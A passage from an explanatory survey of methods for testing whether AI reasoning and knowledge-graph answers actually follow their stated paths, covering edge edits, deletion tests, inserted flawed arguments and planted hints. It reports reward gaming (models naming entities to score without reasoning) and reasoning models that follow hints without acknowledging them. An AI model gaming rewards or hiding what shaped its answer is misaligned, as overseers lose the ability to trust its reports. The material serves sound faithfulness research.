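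*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for this during training. Every 20 steps, the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family score the same responses. A widening gap between their scores is the warning sign, because a grader that always scores too high by the same amount would produce a constant gap. The method also tracks the share of criteria that the training grader accepts and the stronger one rejects.

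The same check would suit a path reward. For a model trained on entity coverage, people could regularly read a sample of responses and measure the share of named entities that appear in a correct statement supporting the answer. If coverage rose while that share fell, the model would be learning to name entities without reasoning from them. Edge F1 would take less work to measure and could serve as a second check, since it penalises wrong relations and irrelevant edges. But it still rewards naming the reference entities, so it is less independent of the training reward than human reading.

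## Testing whether the path produced the answer

Even if every edge a model outputs is true and relevant, the model may have reached its answer some other way. A system that recalls from memory that Ada's paternal grandfather came from Leeds can still retrieve or write out the whole reference path. It gets an edge F1 of 1 and a path edit distance of 0, the same as a system that derived the answer from the path.

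An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing the path. If (Carl, place of birth, York) replaces (Carl, place of birth, Leeds), a system that uses this edge should now answer "York", while one that relies on memory will probably still answer "Leeds". *Project Ariadne* (2026) defines this kind of test for an agent's reasoning steps, where f is the process that turns a question q and steps s₁ to sₙ into an answer:

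- Original answer: a = f(q, s₁, …, sₙ)
- Answer after replacing step k with s′ₖ: a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, s*ₖ₊₁, …, s*ₙ)

The agent rewrites the steps after step k, because changing step k may lead to different later steps. If the answer changes in the way the new step implies, step k affected the answer.

Each edit tests only the edge it changes. To test whether a system follows the middle of Ada's path, the experimenter could replace (Ben, father, Carl) with (Ben, father, Frank), where Frank was born in York.

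Some systems need less testing. In THESEUS, the path determines the answer by design, though memory can still influence which edges the agent picks. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* labels each answer by the component that produced it. A "structured" answer comes straight from the graph, and a "parametric" one comes from the model's memory. The graph's contribution is unclear only for "synthesis" answers, where the model uses its own knowledge to choose among candidates from the graph.

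### Changing facts in the graph

Dell’Oro, in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a master's thesis from the 2025–26 academic year, changed the names of the correct answers throughout the graphs for 1,462 WebQSP questions. There were four versions. A language model wrote slight, significant and comical changes to most names, and the last version replaced names with meaningless eight-character strings. Years and numbers changed by fixed amounts. Each response then got one of three labels:

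- Adherent: it matches the changed answer in the graph.
- Resistant: it matches the original answer.
- Incorrect: it matches neither.

Dell’Oro tested three methods. Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) and Think-on-Graph appeared in earlier sections. Graph Constrained Reasoning (GCR) prevents the model from generating any path that isn't in the graph. Think-on-Graph found no path at all in 77% of runs with GPT-4.1-nano and 50% with the larger GPT-4.1, so its results reveal little about how models use paths. The table gives the results for the other two with GPT-4.1-nano, in per cent:

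| Change to the answer | GCR: adherent | GCR: resistant | GCR: incorrect | RoG: adherent | RoG: resistant | RoG: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | – | 13 | 80 | – | 20 |
| Slight | 64 | 10 | 26 | 50 | 21 | 30 |
| Significant | 52 | 11 | 37 | 39 | 20 | 41 |
| Comical | 63 | 10 | 27 | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Meaningless string | 24 | 21 | 55 | 7 | 35 | 58 |

Memory explains only part of the fall in adherence. With slight changes, GCR's adherence dropped by 23 points, but only 10% of its answers were the original answers. The other 13 points came from additional incorrect answers. Some of these came after failed searches, because the new names also made GCR's path generator a little worse.

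A fairer test uses only questions that the model could answer without the graph and for which the search found a correct path. On these, after slight changes, GCR gave the changed answer 72% of the time and the original 11%. For RoG, the figures were 57% and 26%. So both usually followed the graph rather than memory. The larger GPT-4.1 followed the graph about as often, though Dell'Oro tested it on only 86 questions.

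An adherent answer is good evidence that the model took the answer from the retrieved paths, since it couldn't have remembered an invented name, but weak evidence that it followed the steps. Dell’Oro changed only the names of answers, so a model that copied the last name on a path without reading the rest would also count as adherent.

A resistant answer shows that the model could answer without the path and preferred its own knowledge when the two disagreed, but the model may still use paths that agree with what it knows. The edit itself may also have made the model distrust the path. When the edits used meaningless strings, RoG with the larger GPT-4.1 gave the original answer to 67% of the questions for which it knew the answer and had a correct path. But a string of random characters looks like a database error, so it is reasonable to reject it.

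The instructions can also change the result. Dell'Oro's prompts told the models to follow the supplied information, which probably raised adherence. The wording also affected the score in Canedo's test with unrelated facts. When the prompt let the models use their own knowledge, F1 was 0.551 on questions they could already answer and 0.006 on the rest, so the correct answers they still gave came from memory.

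Changing a middle edge would test the chain itself. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses this kind of design. The prompt gives a premise that changes one hop of a two-hop fact, and the model must combine it with the other hop from memory. For Ada, the prompt might be "Suppose Ben's father were Frank. Where was Ada's paternal grandfather born?" A model that answers "York" can't have copied it from the prompt, so that answer is better evidence of reasoning along the chain than repeating a changed name.

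### Corrupting or deleting the evidence

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020), a peer-reviewed study of older and much smaller models, went further and perturbed every edge in the models' graph of everyday concepts. The models combined this graph with a text encoder and highlighted the paths they had weighted most heavily. Researchers had treated these paths as explanations.

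On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one model scored 62.0% without the graph and 66.8% with it. It still scored 66.8% after Raman and colleagues deleted all but ten of the graph's edges. When they trained a program to replace relations with unlikely ones while keeping accuracy high, the model scored 67.3%. The benefit of the graph therefore didn't depend on what its edges meant, so the paths can't explain why the graph helped. This doesn't prove that every highlighted path was irrelevant, because individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same.

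On CommonsenseQA, randomly swapping relations lowered the same model's accuracy from 56.9% to 53.4%, which is what it scored without a graph. The relations did matter on this dataset, so an edit test on one dataset doesn't reliably show how the same model uses a graph on another.

Deletion tests on newer agents give a more encouraging result. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, studied an agent that explores a graph and then cites the entities supporting its answer. They built a graph from 30 questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA and excluded the five questions that the model could answer from memory. On the remaining 25:

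| Change to the graph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Cited entities removed | 36% |
| Same number of uncited items removed at random | 84% |
| Everything except the cited entities removed | 68% |
| Entities visited but not cited removed | 68% |

The random-removal control shows that the drop to 36% came from losing the cited entities and not just from damage to the graph. But 6 of the 19 originally correct answers stayed correct without the cited entities, so the citations weren't always necessary. They weren't always sufficient either, since two versions of the agent with stricter citation rules scored 72% and 80% on the full graph but 24% and 28% when they had only their own citations.

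Each question accounts for four percentage points here, so only the largest differences are convincing. Terrenzi and colleagues also started a new run after each deletion. The new agent searched a different graph and may have taken a different route, so its failure shows that the cited entities were useful for finding an answer, but not exactly how the first agent used them. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) comes closer to testing the answer step alone. It removes one entity, edge or segment from a path the system has already retrieved and checks whether the answer changes.

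### Asking the component questions

If a model doesn't know who Ben's father is, it can't have reached Leeds by reasoning through Carl from memory. An experimenter can check whether the model knows each fact by asking for it separately. In *Omanic*, Gu and colleagues did this for 967 four-hop questions and grouped the results by how many of the four component questions a model got wrong.

When models answered every component of a question correctly, they still got the full question right only about 60% of the time without written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning raised this to about 82%, a gain of 21.9 points. When models got three components wrong, written reasoning made almost no difference (−0.7 points) because it couldn't supply the missing facts.

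The 60% is also an overestimate of how often models combined the facts, because each question has four options. If a model works out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a one-in-four chance of success, then:

- k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.60
- k = (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47

On this assumption, models worked out the answer to just under half of the questions for which they seemed to know every fact. When models write out their reasoning, the same calculation gives about 76%.

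Answering every component question correctly shows that a model could have followed the intended path, but not that it did. A correct final answer with a wrong component answer is more informative because it suggests that the model guessed or took a shortcut. However, the model might also have misunderstood a component question that it would have handled well in context.

The test is also biased in the other direction. The component questions are multiple-choice too, so a model can guess the right answer without having learned the fact. They also state each intermediate step, which may help the model recall a fact it wouldn't have retrieved from the full question alone. Some of the 40% of failures may therefore come from missing facts rather than a failure to combine them.

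### Two hops without writing them down

The two-hop test by Yang and colleagues, from 2024, used component questions together with filters against shortcuts. Besides removing queries whose topic entity and answer occurred in the same document, they removed queries that a model could answer with the topic missing. If a model names the right Olympic host country even when the query says "the person" instead of Scarlett Johansson, its answer to the full query may be a guess. They also excluded responses that wrote out the year. Their score is:

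Latent composability = two-hop queries answered correctly / two-hop queries for which the model knows both facts

GPT-4o scored 7.6% on this measure, compared with 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. The low figure mostly reflects queries whose linking entity is a year, the type on which models did worst. These make up 6,975 of the 7,232 queries (96%). The often-quoted 80% for countries is based on only 166 queries. A similar dataset without the filters gave scores about three times as high, which shows how much shortcuts can inflate scores on such a test.

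Yang and colleagues could inspect the training data of one small model, OLMo 7B, in the order the model saw it. Among 110 cases where the model knew both facts at some point and probably wasn't guessing, they found 13 where it also answered the two-hop query correctly. In 12 of these, it learned the separate facts first. The topic and answer never appeared together in training, so this is strong evidence that models can combine facts internally, but also that OLMo rarely did.

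Later work hasn't removed the difficulty:

- *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning modes off. They combined facts that they knew from memory in 37 to 64% of two-hop questions, and in at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Given three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, no model reliably beat guessing when asked for a birth year that took two hops to find.
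- Earlier analyses of models' internal activity, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises, found that a model can retrieve the linking entity and then fail to use it.

The ImplicitHop percentages aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 7.6%, because ImplicitHop's questions aren't mostly about years. Its results show how memory can hide a failure to follow a path. When the prompt contained all the facts under invented names, the models answered at least 94% of questions correctly up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi answered 29% correctly and the other two did no better than chance, but with real names the three models scored 36 to 71%. As in HiddenPathQA's test with renamed entities, real names gave the models a second way to find the answer.

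Preventing a model from writing out its steps is an intervention. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write them out. It therefore needed to write something before it could answer most of these queries, so its written reasoning wasn't just added afterwards. But the comparison removes all the text at once, so it can't show which steps mattered.

### Changing the written reasoning

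An experimenter can test individual steps by stopping the reasoning early. If a model answers "Leeds" after writing only "Ada's father is Ben", it didn't need to write the remaining steps. It may still have worked through them internally, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that it took a shortcut. In earlier experiments on Claude models, which Young (introduced below) reviews, researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. The effect on answers varied widely between tasks.

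Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments. Han and colleagues scored only cases where the argument supported a different answer from the one the model had given by itself. They call a model's reasoning faithful if it meets two conditions:

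- Stance consistency: the reasoning, explanation and answer support the same conclusion, or the model identifies what was wrong when it changes course. This must hold both with and without the inserted argument.
- Causal influence: the inserted argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

Suppose that a model normally answers "Leeds" with consistent reasoning, and the inserted text states that Ben's father is Frank, who was born in York. The definitions give these verdicts:

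| What the model does next | Consistent? | Influenced? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts Frank and answers "York" | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Reasons towards York, then answers "Leeds" without explanation | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Switches to Carl without comment and answers "Leeds" | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Points out that Ben's father is Carl, not Frank, and answers "Leeds" | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

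The last verdict is hard to defend, because a model that finds and explains the mistake has clearly taken the text into account. It fails only because its answer did not change.

Across twelve open-weight reasoning models, 49.7% of the scored cases were unfaithful. Faithfulness ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion and fewer from a lack of influence, so openly corrected mistakes probably don't account for most of the total. Faithfulness was lowest in code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%), where Han and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to correct an error silently. After controlling for model and task, they found almost no correlation between faithfulness and accuracy.

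Training may contribute to unfaithful reasoning. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithfulness rate from 60.1% to 46.3% in one model family and from 61.4% to 50.9% in another. Han and colleagues point out that such training mostly rewards correct answers and formatting, and doesn't require the reasoning to lead to the answer.

If a model follows the inserted argument, text in that position can steer its answer, but this doesn't prove that the model's own text normally does so. A model may treat an argument written by o3 differently from one it wrote itself. This problem is worse for closed models, whose developers often block direct edits to the reasoning. Han and colleagues tried placing the argument in the conversation instead, but the models often treated it as a user message, so the main results cover only open models.

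### Planting a hint

Another approach adds a hint to the prompt instead of changing the reasoning. Suppose the prompt about Ada includes the remark "A professor thinks the answer is York". If the model switches from Leeds to York, the remark influenced it. If its reasoning then gives a family history ending in York without mentioning the professor, the reasoning omits something that changed the answer.

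In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and information about how the answer would be graded.

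The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't describe reasoning models in general. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final responses, so someone who reads only the response would miss most of them.

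The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. In Anthropic's test, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39%.

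When a model follows a hint without mentioning it, the written reasoning is an incomplete account of what produced the answer. This is one of the clearest negative results because the experimenter knows what changed. If the reasoning does mention the hint, it includes one influence on the answer, but the other steps may have had no effect. The test also doesn't measure how often written reasoning omits influences in ordinary use, since most prompts contain no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) addresses this by looking for contradictions in responses to prompts without planted hints. For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and justify it differently each time.

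### Checking the tests themselves

None of these experiments starts with a model whose true reasons are known, so researchers can't easily tell when a test is wrong. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates models with known reasons by editing the information they store. One edited model might store that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both answer "No" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. A sound test should rate the explanation "She is a lawyer" as more faithful for the second model than for the first.

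The same method could check a graph-editing test. Researchers could train one model to answer from the supplied path and another to answer from memory, with both writing out the reference path each time. The two models would have identical path scores and, on an unedited graph, identical answers. If their answers still matched after researchers changed one edge, the test would be no better than the path score at telling the models apart.
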